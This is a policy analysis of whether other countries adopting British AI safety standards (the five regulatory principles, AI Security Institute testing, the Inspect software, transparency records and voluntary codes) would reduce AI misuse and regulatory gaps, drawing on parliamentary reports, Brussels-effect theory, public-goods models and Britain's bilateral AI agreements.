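# Adopting British AI safety standards abroad: does it reduce misuse and regulatory gaps?

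## British AI standards and what it means to adopt them

Britain has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Instead, existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, and a state institute tests the most capable AI models with their developers' consent. Britain also has voluntary codes and a public record of the algorithms that government departments use. British governments have offered parts of this system to other countries since 2023, and the current government has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

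The case for adopting British AI standards is that doing so should reduce a country's AI misuse and regulatory gaps. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as in fraud, cyberattacks or making sexual images of real people without their consent. Regulatory gaps are places where harmful conduct falls outside the rules or beyond the reach of anyone who would enforce them. Both benefits depend on what exactly the country adopts, and "standard" is used loosely in this debate. Most of what Britain offers does not meet the strict definition of a technical standard, which is a specification from a standards body that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

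### What Britain has to offer

The five principles come from the March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should be appropriately transparent and explainable, and they should treat people fairly. Someone should be accountable for them, and people harmed by an AI decision should be able to contest it and get redress. Ministers left existing regulators to apply the principles instead of creating a new one, so the medicines regulator covers diagnostic software, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers credit scoring. Ministers expected to legally require regulators to have due regard to the principles, but Parliament has not passed an AI bill that would create this duty.

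The approach has outlasted two changes of Prime Minister. In September 2026, Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that existing regulators would continue to govern most AI systems "at the point of use". In practice, regulation falls mainly on the hospital, bank or employer that uses a system, and much less on the laboratory that built it. This matters a good deal for misuse because, unlike a bank buying a scoring model, a fraudster who clones a voice will not read a regulator's guidance. A country that copied only the five principles would have sensible rules for lawful users of AI, but very little that reached criminals or the companies whose models they use.

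Those companies deal instead with the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), often before release. They look at whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, how well it can break into computer systems, and how easily an attacker can get round its safeguards against misuse. The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them.

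AISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It has no statutory power and developers deal with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026). Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explained in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a company can therefore keep an unreleased model from AISI, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when it disagrees with AISI's assessment of a model.

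Other countries can use some of AISI's work without any company's permission. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its testing software, under an open-source licence, so anyone can download and alter it. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model (and can give it tools, such as a command line), and a "scorer" that marks the results. Because these parts are separate, a tester in Kenya could run British tasks on a different model, or write new tasks in Swahili and keep everything else. Inspect is probably the cheapest British standard to adopt. Anyone can use it to test a model that is already on sale, but testers still depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model or a version without its safeguards.

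The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government first published in 2021, covers the state's own use of AI. Public bodies fill in a template for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with the public directly. They explain what the tool does, why they use it, what data went into it, who is responsible for it and how a person can appeal, and the government publishes the record online. Central departments have had to do this since February 2024 under government policy, not statute. Such a record may expose a badly designed benefits tool, but it does not directly address fraud or hacking by outsiders.

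The voluntary codes come closer. Before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the government published nine sets of practices for frontier AI developers, including one on preventing and monitoring misuse of their models. A code on the cyber security of AI followed in January 2025. In a wider sense, the British offer also includes two codes from neighbouring fields, because other governments have already copied them. One is a 2018 code on the security of internet-connected consumer devices, and the other is a children's design code for online services, which is based on data protection law.

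### The missing AI law

Businesses that deploy AI in Britain remain bound by data protection, equality and consumer law and by the rules of their own sectors, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) pointed out. But Parliament has never passed an act specifically about AI, with duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour promised binding rules for those companies in its 2024 manifesto, but no bill followed.

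The most thorough call for one came on 14 September 2026 in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which followed an inquiry with ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions. The committee of MPs and peers described the law on AI as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so people who are harmed may have nowhere to complain. The committee also thought that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a danger. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to block one that poses an unacceptable risk.

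The committee proposed an AI Bill with duties that increase with risk. The bill would ban some uses, require advance approval for others, and make companies throughout the supply chain carry out due diligence. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish breaches. Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the committee, said no country has AI regulation that is fit for purpose. He included Britain, which bears on any plan to export the British approach.

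The government responded on 20 November, six days after its two-month deadline. According to Business Quarter, the response stressed the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators. Two days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published a list of ten gaps in the British framework. The committee found that Britain has not defined which risks from AI are acceptable. It also found that Britain has no statutory right of access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, no mandatory reporting of incidents and no power to stop a deployment. Controls on what developers do with models internally are weak, as are safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The last two gaps concern liability rules and protection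 for whistleblowers.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham was asked about an AI Bill on 30 November by the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons select committee chairs. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, Business Quarter reported. He wants the G20 to agree to those principles in a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. He conceded that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. There is no timetable for an AI Bill, but ministers have not ruled one out. In a September letter to the business committee's chair, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

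There is a reasonable argument for seeking international agreement before passing a domestic law. Most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the business committee itself acknowledged, so a British statute might bind the firms least able to cause harm. But the government could do both, and the human rights committee recommended a domestic law as well as a leading role in international agreements. Delaying the law also leaves the government in an awkward position, because Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risk, but British law currently requires neither of frontier developers.

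Britain has no frontier AI act for other countries to copy. They can adopt its principles, test methods, software, templates and codes, and they can ask for help. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham offered other countries AISI's expertise. But in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he disclaimed any "unique approach that is going to be the one that everyone must adopt".

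### A ladder of adoption

Governments mean very different things when they say they have "adopted" a foreign standard. The table lists these in rough order of commitment. Several examples come from outside AI, because AI has no examples yet or only weak ones.

| Rung | What the adopting country does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citing | Refers to a British document or endorses it | Agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines on secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led in 2023 |
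| Copying into guidance | Issues the content as its own advice | Australia based its 2020 code for connected consumer devices on the British code of 2018 |
| Founding a similar institute | Sets up a public body to test AI | Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 |
| Sharing tests | Runs tests jointly or exchanges methods and results | The American and British institutes published a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic, in November 2024 |
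| Using a technical standard in procurement | Buys only from suppliers that meet it | Public buyers in many countries ask IT suppliers for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard that grew out of the British standard BS 7799 |
| Enacting it in law | Makes the content binding | California modelled a 2022 act on the British children's design code |
| Recognising certificates | Accepts another country's approval in place of its own | Finland and Singapore have recognised each other's security labels for connected devices since 2021, under a European standard with roots in the British code |

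More legally binding forms of adoption may not have more practical effect. A shared test can lead a developer to fix a weakness within weeks, whereas a statute can be held up in court for years or come into force without funding. Countries also adopt some forms without others. A government can write a British technical standard into its contracts without having an AI institute, and it can found an institute without copying any British text.

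How much founding an institute achieves depends on what the new body can do. Britain's AISI has money, several years of practice and working relations with the main developers. A new institute in a small country would start with a mandate but might have no unreleased models to test, because developers would have no obligation to provide them. Sharing tests may serve such a country better. Britain chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes and similar bodies whose members include the United States, the European Union and France. AISI also exchanges information with its counterparts on the capabilities and risks of frontier models.

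The fullest form of adoption, recognising British certificates, is not available for frontier AI because AISI does not issue them. When the government set up the institute in 2023, it said that testing would not aim to declare any system safe, because the available methods might not justify such a verdict. That caution is scientifically sound, but it means that foreign regulators can read AISI's findings but cannot treat them as approval.

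### Three kinds of regulatory gap

Reducing regulatory gaps is also complicated, because harmful conduct can escape regulation in three different ways, and each needs its own remedy.

Some regulatory gaps exist because there is no rule. The business committee lists clear cases: a British developer need not report a serious incident with a frontier model merely because it is serious, and no British authority can halt the release of an open-weight model on safety grounds. Citing a standard or copying it into guidance does not close such a gap, because guidance is not binding. Writing the standard into law does, while requiring it in procurement closes the gap only for suppliers who want the contract.

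Two countries' rules sometimes conflict. Suppose one government tells AI providers to keep users' prompts for a year so that investigators can trace abuse, and another tells them to delete the same prompts within a month. A company that serves both countries from one system has to break a rule, split its service or leave a market, and victims in one of the countries may lose in practice a protection they have in law. Common definitions and mutual recognition are the natural remedies. Adopting a British standard helps if the adopting country's main trading partners use it too. If they follow other rules, adoption could create a new conflict.

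The third possibility is a rule that nobody enforces. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In February 2026 regulators warned the human rights committee that legal powers alone would not be enough, and the hearing focused on their need for more funding and closer cooperation. A country that copies a British text still needs its own trained inspectors and budget, and it may have no practical way to compel a company with no office or assets on its territory. A poor country could therefore enact an ambitious British-style law but be unable to enforce it, in which case the law might not help victims of fraud.

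### From adoption to less misuse

The claim that British standards reduce misuse involves four steps. A government adopts a standard, someone implements it with staff, money and procedures, companies change their conduct as a result, and people then misuse AI less than they otherwise would have.

A government might adopt the British practice of testing safeguards against fraud by announcing a testing unit. It implements the practice when the unit hires testers, gains access to the main chatbots and tries to make them write convincing fake bank messages. Company conduct changes when a developer learns that its model complies too readily and retrains it to refuse. Misuse falls if fraudsters then send fewer such messages, or less convincing ones, and fewer people lose money.

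Adoption can fail at each step. Britain itself was slow to implement its algorithmic transparency record. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, eleven months after the government had made the record compulsory for central departments. The ministers who set that requirement directly controlled the departments. A foreign government adopting a British standard would start with less leverage over private companies than those ministers had over their own departments.

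The British system is voluntary, so implementing it does not guarantee that companies will change what they do. If AISI's testers find a weakness, the developer may decline to fix it or disagree that it is a weakness. Developers do have reasons to cooperate, such as protecting their reputations and avoiding stricter laws, and testers can offer skills that a company lacks. How often these reasons are enough is an empirical question.

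The last step is the hardest, because people who misuse AI have alternatives. If one provider's model refuses, a fraudster can try another provider or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Displacement is the share of prevented misuse that reappears through another tool, provider or country. The business committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. If displacement were complete, a standard could change the conduct of every company it reached without reducing total misuse.

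These losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that adoption leads to implementation 70% of the time, that implementation changes company conduct 70% of the time, and that changed conduct reduces misuse 70% of the time. Then about a third of adoptions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34) reduce misuse, even though each step is fairly likely on its own. Adoption can also close a regulatory gap without reducing misuse, because a new law supplies the missing rule on the day it takes effect, even if no company changes its conduct.

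A fall in misuse would not prove that adoption had caused it. A developer that repairs a safeguard after a test in London will often repair it for customers everywhere, including those in countries that never adopted the standards. Isolating the effect of adoption would require comparing the adopting country with the same country without the standards, which nobody can observe. A rise in reported attacks would not prove that the standards had no effect, either. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Britain has had its standards for longer than any country that might adopt them, so the figure shows that they do not prevent a sharp rise in reported attacks. But the rise might have been steeper without them, or just the same, and part of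 it may come from victims getting better at recognising and reporting AI-assisted attacks.

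## Theory: when one country's rules change conduct in another

A government that adopts another country's AI standard could borrow expertise, lower costs for companies that sell in both countries, bargain harder with large developers, and help close havens where people misuse AI freely. These gains work through different mechanisms, and for some of them Britain is not the obvious country to copy.

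### What an adopting country could gain

Few governments can hire people who know how to test a frontier model, so a ready-made standard saves them work. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described copying rules as a way for developing countries to hand part of their regulatory work to an agency with more money and experience. She added that European Union rules are easy to copy because they are precise, detailed and available in several languages. Britain's five principles are short, so a country that copied them would still have most of the work to do. The tests AISI publishes are better suited to copying because a less experienced team can run them as written.

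Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, separated the cost of meeting a rule from the cost of proving that a product meets it. A company can save on both when two countries have the same rule, because it can reuse much of its design and most of its paperwork. But it saves only if it already bears those costs in the first country. Frontier developers have binding AI duties in the EU but not in Britain, so a government that mainly wanted to spare them expense would probably do better to copy the EU's rules.

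Countries have more bargaining power over developers when many of them adopt the same rule. A developer can ignore a country that brings in half a percent of its sales, but thirty such countries make up 15%, which is hard to give up. This works only if each country is ready to shut out a developer that refuses to comply. A shared voluntary code doesn't threaten developers with exclusion, though it may help governments agree on what they want before they ask for it.

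Closing a haven mostly helps people in other countries. If criminals run fraud operations from a state with no relevant rules, and that state adopts and enforces some, victims abroad benefit while the adopting government pays. That government may need another reason to act, such as aid, trade or pressure from its neighbours.

### Bradford's five conditions, applied to Britain

A rule can also spread when companies follow it worldwide, even where governments do not require it. Researchers call this a de facto effect. A de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the rule into their own law or guidance. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can export its standards without international institutions or the cooperation of other states. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explained that this happens through markets rather than political agreement or the threat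 of sanctions. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would be a political agreement.

Bradford's later account gives five conditions for the market route, all of them necessary. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, institutions able to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make the rules strict. The rules must apply to targets that cannot move away, and companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to make a different product for each country.

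Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's. The EU has about 450 million consumers and, by Siegmann and Anderljung's estimate, at least 15% of the world's AI market. Britain has about 69 million people and a little over 3% of the world's economic output. In Siegmann and Anderljung's account, a company facing a new rule decides whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep two versions.

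Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of £1 billion and would have to spend £40 million a year to comply with a rule (the figures are invented, and the example ignores the developer's other costs). If the rule is European and 15% of the developer's revenue comes from the EU, leaving that market would cost it £150 million, so it stays. If the rule is British and 3% of its revenue comes from Britain, leaving would cost £30 million, so it is better off leaving.

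Now suppose the rule is cheap enough that the developer stays in either case. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, it will sell one version everywhere if:

Rc − Vc > Rn − Vn − F − D

Here R is revenue outside the regulating jurisdiction and V is the compliance cost that grows with sales there, with c marking the compliant version and n the non-compliant one. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. If the compliant chatbot loses 0.5% of sales elsewhere because it refuses some requests that customers want answered, the loss is £4.85 million under the British rule and £4.25 million under the European one. If V is the same for both versions, F is zero and D is £6 million, the developer sells the compliant chatbot worldwide in both cases, because the lost sales are less than the cost of a second version. The size of the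 regulating market has very little effect on whether the developer maintains two versions, although it matters a great deal to whether the developer stays in that market.

Britain does best on regulatory capacity, at least on the technical side, where it has AISI. But Siegmann and Anderljung also count the ability to punish companies that do not comply, which AISI lacks. The EU can fine developers but is weaker on technical capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers were about to begin.

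Britain falls short on strictness. A rule changes conduct abroad only if it requires something that companies are not already doing to satisfy another government, and AISI's tests, however thorough, are voluntary. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an assessment of the 2023 white paper, warned that weaker domestic checks and dependence on EU decisions could make Britain a "reluctant follower".

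The condition that targets cannot move away comes from a contrast between capital and consumers. An investment fund can leave a country with burdensome rules, but shoppers stay put, so companies that want to sell to them must follow local rules. British chatbot users are just as immobile. Misuse complicates this because the people whose conduct the standard aims to change are also customers, and they would prefer a product without safeguards. Siegmann and Anderljung made the general point that demand responds more to regulation when buyers have close substitutes at a similar price. For many kinds of misuse, a free open-weight model is such a substitute.

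Bradford put most weight on whether companies can divide their products by country. Sometimes the law prevents it, since two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the technology does, as when engineers build privacy protection into a product from the start. Separate versions may also be possible but too expensive, or a company may worry about appearing to care less for some customers than others. Siegmann and Anderljung added a useful test for AI, which they called "early forking". Separate versions are expensive when the rule requires a change early in a system's development.

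This condition gives Britain its best chance of influence. If AISI finds that a model will help with a cyberattack and the developer retrains it to refuse, offering the rest of the world a second version that still helps would be expensive and would damage the developer's reputation. A filter on the finished product, an age check or a warning label is much easier to apply in only one country, and companies do this.

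Britain's market is unlikely to produce a "London effect", but Britain has some influence through its technical skill, developers' goodwill and the difficulty of making separate versions of a trained model for different countries. Safeguards that spread this way also protect countries that haven't adopted British standards, so adoption can add less when this route works well.

### A forecast for the EU's AI Act

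The EU is a far better candidate for this kind of influence, so its experience gives a rough upper limit on what Britain could expect. In August 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of it. They expected the strongest de facto effect among large American companies selling "high-risk" systems, the category with the most demanding rules. Their leading examples were medical devices and some software for managing workers. They expected a weaker effect from rules on credit scoring and government systems, because those markets are more regional. They expected the weakest effect from outright bans, because a banned product has no compliant version to sell elsewhere.

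Others expected less from the start. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (June 2022), Alex Engler of Brookings agreed that the Act would affect AI systems around the world and inspire similar laws, but predicted only a limited Brussels effect. Engler used the term only for cases where the EU sets rules alone and they become worldwide standards because its market is attractive. Siegmann and Anderljung used it for any spread of EU rules, to any degree, so the two forecasts differed less than they appear to.

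The main part of the 2022 forecast is still untested. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring start to apply in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The EU postponed both dates when it amended the Act in 2026.

Rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the original proposal, have moved faster. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI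 Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice for them, the European Commission reports.

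These companies sell in the EU and are obeying EU law there, but this becomes a de facto effect only if they treat customers elsewhere the same way. They almost certainly do for some duties. For example, a developer assesses whether a model could help with a biological weapon once for each model, and has little reason to repeat the assessment for each country. Siegmann and Anderljung expected only a weak effect for labels on AI-generated content, because a company can add them for European users alone.

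The broadest data on companies come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which looked at 2,973 of them. It found that 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the EU AI Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports the foundation's finding that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. If that share applies to the same group, it amounts to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in the EU and have to comply anyway, and a company can cite a law in its annual report without changing a product. The foundation described the effect as "not yet broad-based" and found it strongest where companies have a commercial reason to align.

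Those commercial reasons can affect suppliers far down a supply chain. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which drew on evidence from four African countries, distinguished four ways the Act can affect an organisation outside the EU. The law may apply directly, a European customer may write its requirements into a contract, the organisation may in practice need to show good AI governance to win European business, or a regulator at home may start to ask questions. A British hospital or ministry could likewise write British AI standards into its contracts, and a supplier in Accra might then have to follow them long before Ghana's government considered such standards.

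Governments have copied the Act less than many expected. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CEPA, found few imitators and named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the European model. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. CEPA allowed that the Act could still gain momentum, for example if a scandal made politicians want a ready-made law. According to Uuk, the EU is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, rather than relying on its market alone. Bradford's theory suggests it would do so where its market influence falls short.

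If a binding law backed by a market several times the size of Britain's has had such a limited effect so far, voluntary British standards are unlikely to spread far through market pressure, and other governments would have to choose to adopt them.

### Why governments copy one another

Political scientists usually distinguish four ways a policy spreads from one government to another. In learning, a government copies a policy because it has seen the policy work. In competition, it copies the policy to avoid losing trade or investment. In coercion, a more powerful state or a lender makes copying the policy a condition of something the government needs. In imitation, the government copies the policy because a country it respects has it, without waiting to see results.

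Siegmann and Anderljung grouped the routes a little differently for the EU. They treated imitation and learning as two ways of adopting a blueprint. A government imitates if it adopts the blueprint before anyone knows the results, and learns if it does so once good results are in. Their version of coercion is conditionality, such as trade terms that favour countries with equivalent rules. Competition works through lobbying. A multinational that follows a strict rule everywhere is at a disadvantage against local rivals that do not, so it has a motive to ask other governments to impose the rule on everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU regulation that had spread this way, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. They also counted promotion through international bodies as a separate route, which is roughly what Britain is attempting at the G20.

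Only learning gives a government a reason to expect better results from the policy it copies. Suppose half of all the AI standards on offer would reduce misuse and half would do nothing. A government that copies an ally's standard to please the ally has a 50% chance of getting one that works, because the ally's approval is not evidence that the standard works. If the government instead copies only a standard that passed a trial, and such trials reach the right verdict 80% of the time, its chance rises to 80%.

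A country that adopts a standard because of competition or coercion can still end up better off. It may gain exports or a loan, which may be worth more than any reduction in fraud. But these benefits come from agreeing with a trading partner or lender, so the country would gain them even if the standard were ineffective.

Imitation is harder to dismiss, because a government with no experts of its own may reasonably assume that a country with many has chosen well. Siegmann and Anderljung gave the EU's reputation for careful drafting as a reason others copy it. How far to trust a reputation depends on what earned it. AISI's reputation rests on testing models, which is some reason to trust its test methods but very little reason to trust British policy on liability or policing.

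Wide copying does not prove that a rule works. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that more than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, although it had not led to much litigation in the EU itself. They concluded that its spread may have had limited practical effect.

A country that adopted a British AI standard now would mostly be imitating Britain, because nobody has shown that any of these standards reduces misuse. It could still learn narrower things, such as whether AISI's tests find weaknesses that developers then repair. It could also help other countries learn by adopting a standard in one sector first and recording fraud or abuse there before and after.

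### Weakest links and best shots

How much one country's adoption helps the rest of the world depends on how national efforts combine. Economists traditionally added them up, counting every contribution equally. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer (1985) writes this as X = min xi, where xi is the contribution of member i and X is what the whole community receives. His best-known illustration is a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall on his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, however high the others are. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts (X = max xi), as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

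Most real cases lie between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analysed "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions do the most damage but higher ones still help, and "better-shot" goods, for which high contributions do the most good but lower ones still help. One simple way to represent a weaker-link good is the harmonic mean, an average that gives extra weight to low values.

The table shows these rules applied to three countries, with each country's protection against misuse scored from 0 to 1. In the middle column, the only weak country adopts a good standard and its score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. In the right column, two countries are weak and only one of them adopts the standard.

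| How protection combines | Only weak country adopts (0.9, 0.9, 0.2 becomes 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | One of two weak countries adopts (0.9, 0.2, 0.2 becomes 0.9, 0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (minimum) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.2 |
| Weaker link (harmonic mean) | 0.42 to 0.9 | 0.27 to 0.42 |
| Simple average | 0.67 to 0.9 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 0.9 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 0.9 |

The world looks more like the right-hand column, with many weak countries. For a pure weakest-link risk, adoption there achieves nothing until the last weak country joins. Advocates of closing havens usually have in mind the top of the middle column, where one adoption more than quadruples everyone's protection.

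The release of a dangerous open-weight model comes closest to a weakest-link problem, in which the country with the weakest safeguards sets the level of protection for everyone. If one developer anywhere publishes a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, strict rules in other countries cannot undo the release. But only the few countries with developers capable of building such a model affect that minimum level of protection. A country without one would not change it, even by adopting every British standard.

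Cyberattacks across borders look more like a weaker-link problem. Attackers can choose the least protected model, but that model may be less capable. A hospital that installs its security updates is also harder to break into, whichever model the attacker uses. Protection against fraud and sexual image abuse depends still more on local effort. Banks can delay suspicious payments, police can investigate, and a regulator can order a website to remove an image. For these harms, a country's own level of protection matters more to its residents than the worldwide total, so adopting the standards can help a country even if its neighbours don't.

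Finding a flaw in a model is close to a best-shot good. Once AISI has found a way round a chatbot's safeguards and the developer has fixed it for all customers, a second institute that finds the same flaw adds nothing. A new institute helps if it tests what British staff are unlikely to test, such as safeguards in Hausa or scams built around a local mobile payment service. This is a reason for other countries to adopt Britain's tools but choose their own tests.

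The two extremes also give governments different incentives. With a weakest-link good, a country that cuts its own effort may lower everyone's protection, including its own, so it has little to gain from leaving the work to others. With a best-shot good, it can let the strongest country do everything. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where participants contributed in sequence and found, as theory predicted, the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. Governments may behave differently from experimental subjects, and a poor one may fail to match the others because it lacks money rather than incentive. Still, the result suggests that other countries will be willing to let Britain pay for testing frontier models.

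*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) showed that, for weaker-link goods, some international agreements can leave some countries better off than acting alone and none worse off, and that countries would keep these agreements without an outside enforcer. The basic model assumes that all the countries are identical, but G20 countries differ widely. When countries are unequal, the richer ones may have to pay for part of the poorer ones' protection. Britain's offer to share AISI's expertise would be a modest version of that.

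### The case for and against arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a country with weaker rules. If moving is easy, a country that adopts a strict standard loses business and stops little misuse, and governments may weaken their rules to attract companies, which economists call a race to the bottom. AI seems well suited to regulatory arbitrage because a company can serve a chatbot to the whole world from one data centre, and people can run an open-weight model without its developer once it has been released.

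Bradford argued that the race can also push standards up. Companies save money by making one product for every market, so they may build to the strictest rule they face. Moving its head office does not exempt a company from a rule that covers everything sold to local customers. A company gains from leaving a market only if the compliance cost it saves exceeds the cost of moving plus the profit it loses there. A large developer would lose an enormous amount of profit by leaving the EU, but might lose very little by leaving a small adopting country, so it would probably withdraw a product from the small country or never launch it there.

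The two arguments mostly concern different people. Large developers want paying customers, government contracts and a good name, so a rule attached to any of those is hard for them to escape. Someone who runs an anonymous site for making fake nude images has no contracts or reputation to protect and can reopen under another name in a week. The site's customers can move even more easily. A standard that binds large developers may therefore lead to almost no arbitrage among them, while many of the people who misuse AI avoid it.

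Companies can avoid rules on models trained in a country more easily than rules on models sold there. If a country requires tests for every large model trained on its territory, companies have a reason to train elsewhere. Requiring tests for every model offered to its customers does not create that incentive. A country that adopts a British standard and wants to limit arbitrage should therefore apply it to the sale or use of models. This would not stop people from downloading models from abroad, but the country would keep its influence over the products that most of its residents use.

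### How much misuse would adoption prevent?

Some simple arithmetic brings these arguments together. The proportional reduction in a given kind of misuse is roughly:

net reduction = s × c × e × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of misuse that the new rule can reach and that worldwide safeguards do not already prevent. Compliance, c, is the share of that misuse that passes through companies that follow the rule. Effectiveness, e, is the share of attempts that the safeguard stops at those companies. Displacement, d, is the share of stopped misuse that reappears elsewhere.

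Suppose that s is 0.4, c is 0.5, e is 0.6 and d is 0.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for any British AI standard. The net reduction is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084, or 8.4%. If displacement (d) is 0.9 instead, the reduction falls to 1.2%, and even perfect compliance (c = 1) would raise it only to 2.4%. When people can easily switch tools, a government that spends its whole budget on making companies comply will therefore reduce misuse only slightly.

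The value of s depends on how much British influence already reduces misuse without adoption. If developers have trained most of AISI's fixes into the models they sell everywhere, s might be 0.1, and the net reduction would fall from 8.4% to 2.1%. If they have not, more misuse is left for the adopting country to prevent, but they may also be less willing to comply there. A small country gains most when developers have poor safeguards worldwide but it can still make them follow a local rule, and few small countries are in that position.

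The four numbers depend on one another. A weak safeguard mostly stops casual users, many of whom give up. A stronger one also stops determined users, who look for another tool. If raising e from 0.6 to 0.9 also raises d from 0.3 to 0.5, the net reduction rises only from 8.4% to 9%, even though the safeguard stops 50% more attempts. Adoption is therefore probably more effective against a teenager who wants to make a fake image of a classmate than against a criminal group that lives off fraud.

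The right value of d also depends on whether misuse is counted worldwide or only in the adopting country. If a gang responds to tighter rules in one country by targeting pensioners in a neighbouring one, worldwide misuse has not fallen, but the adopting country's residents are safer. Its government could reasonably call that a success. The neighbouring government would see fraud rise, which would give it a reason to adopt the standard too.

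## Official texts: what other governments have agreed with Britain

Britain has agreed to cooperate on AI safety with several governments, including those of the United States, Australia, Germany, Canada and Norway. Britain and each of these five governments intend to share knowledge about testing AI models, and in two cases they also discuss testing models together. None of the five agreed to adopt a British rule or accepted a binding duty.

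### Five agreements compared

The table gives the published terms. The American and Australian agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record what governments intend to do and usually create no legal duties. The other three are joint statements or announcements.

| Agreement | Information sharing | Joint testing | Staff exchange | Technical standards | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
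| United States, April 2024 | Across all the institutes' work, within laws and contracts | At least one joint test | To explore | Work with other governments on international standards | None |
| Australia, 25 May 2026 | Capabilities, risks and test methods | Joint research on testing, but no promised test | Possible, according to Britain | Shared best practice only | None |
| Germany, 30 June 2026 | Evaluation practice | None | Exchanges of knowledge and expertise between teams | None | None |
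| Canada, renewed 13 October 2026 | Capabilities, risks and methods, with intelligence channels for sensitive reports | To explore coordinated evaluations | To explore | Develop compatible standards together | None |
| Norway, 12 November 2026 | Testing practice, capabilities and risks | None | None | Look for ways to cooperate on international standards | None, and ministers expressly ruled them out |

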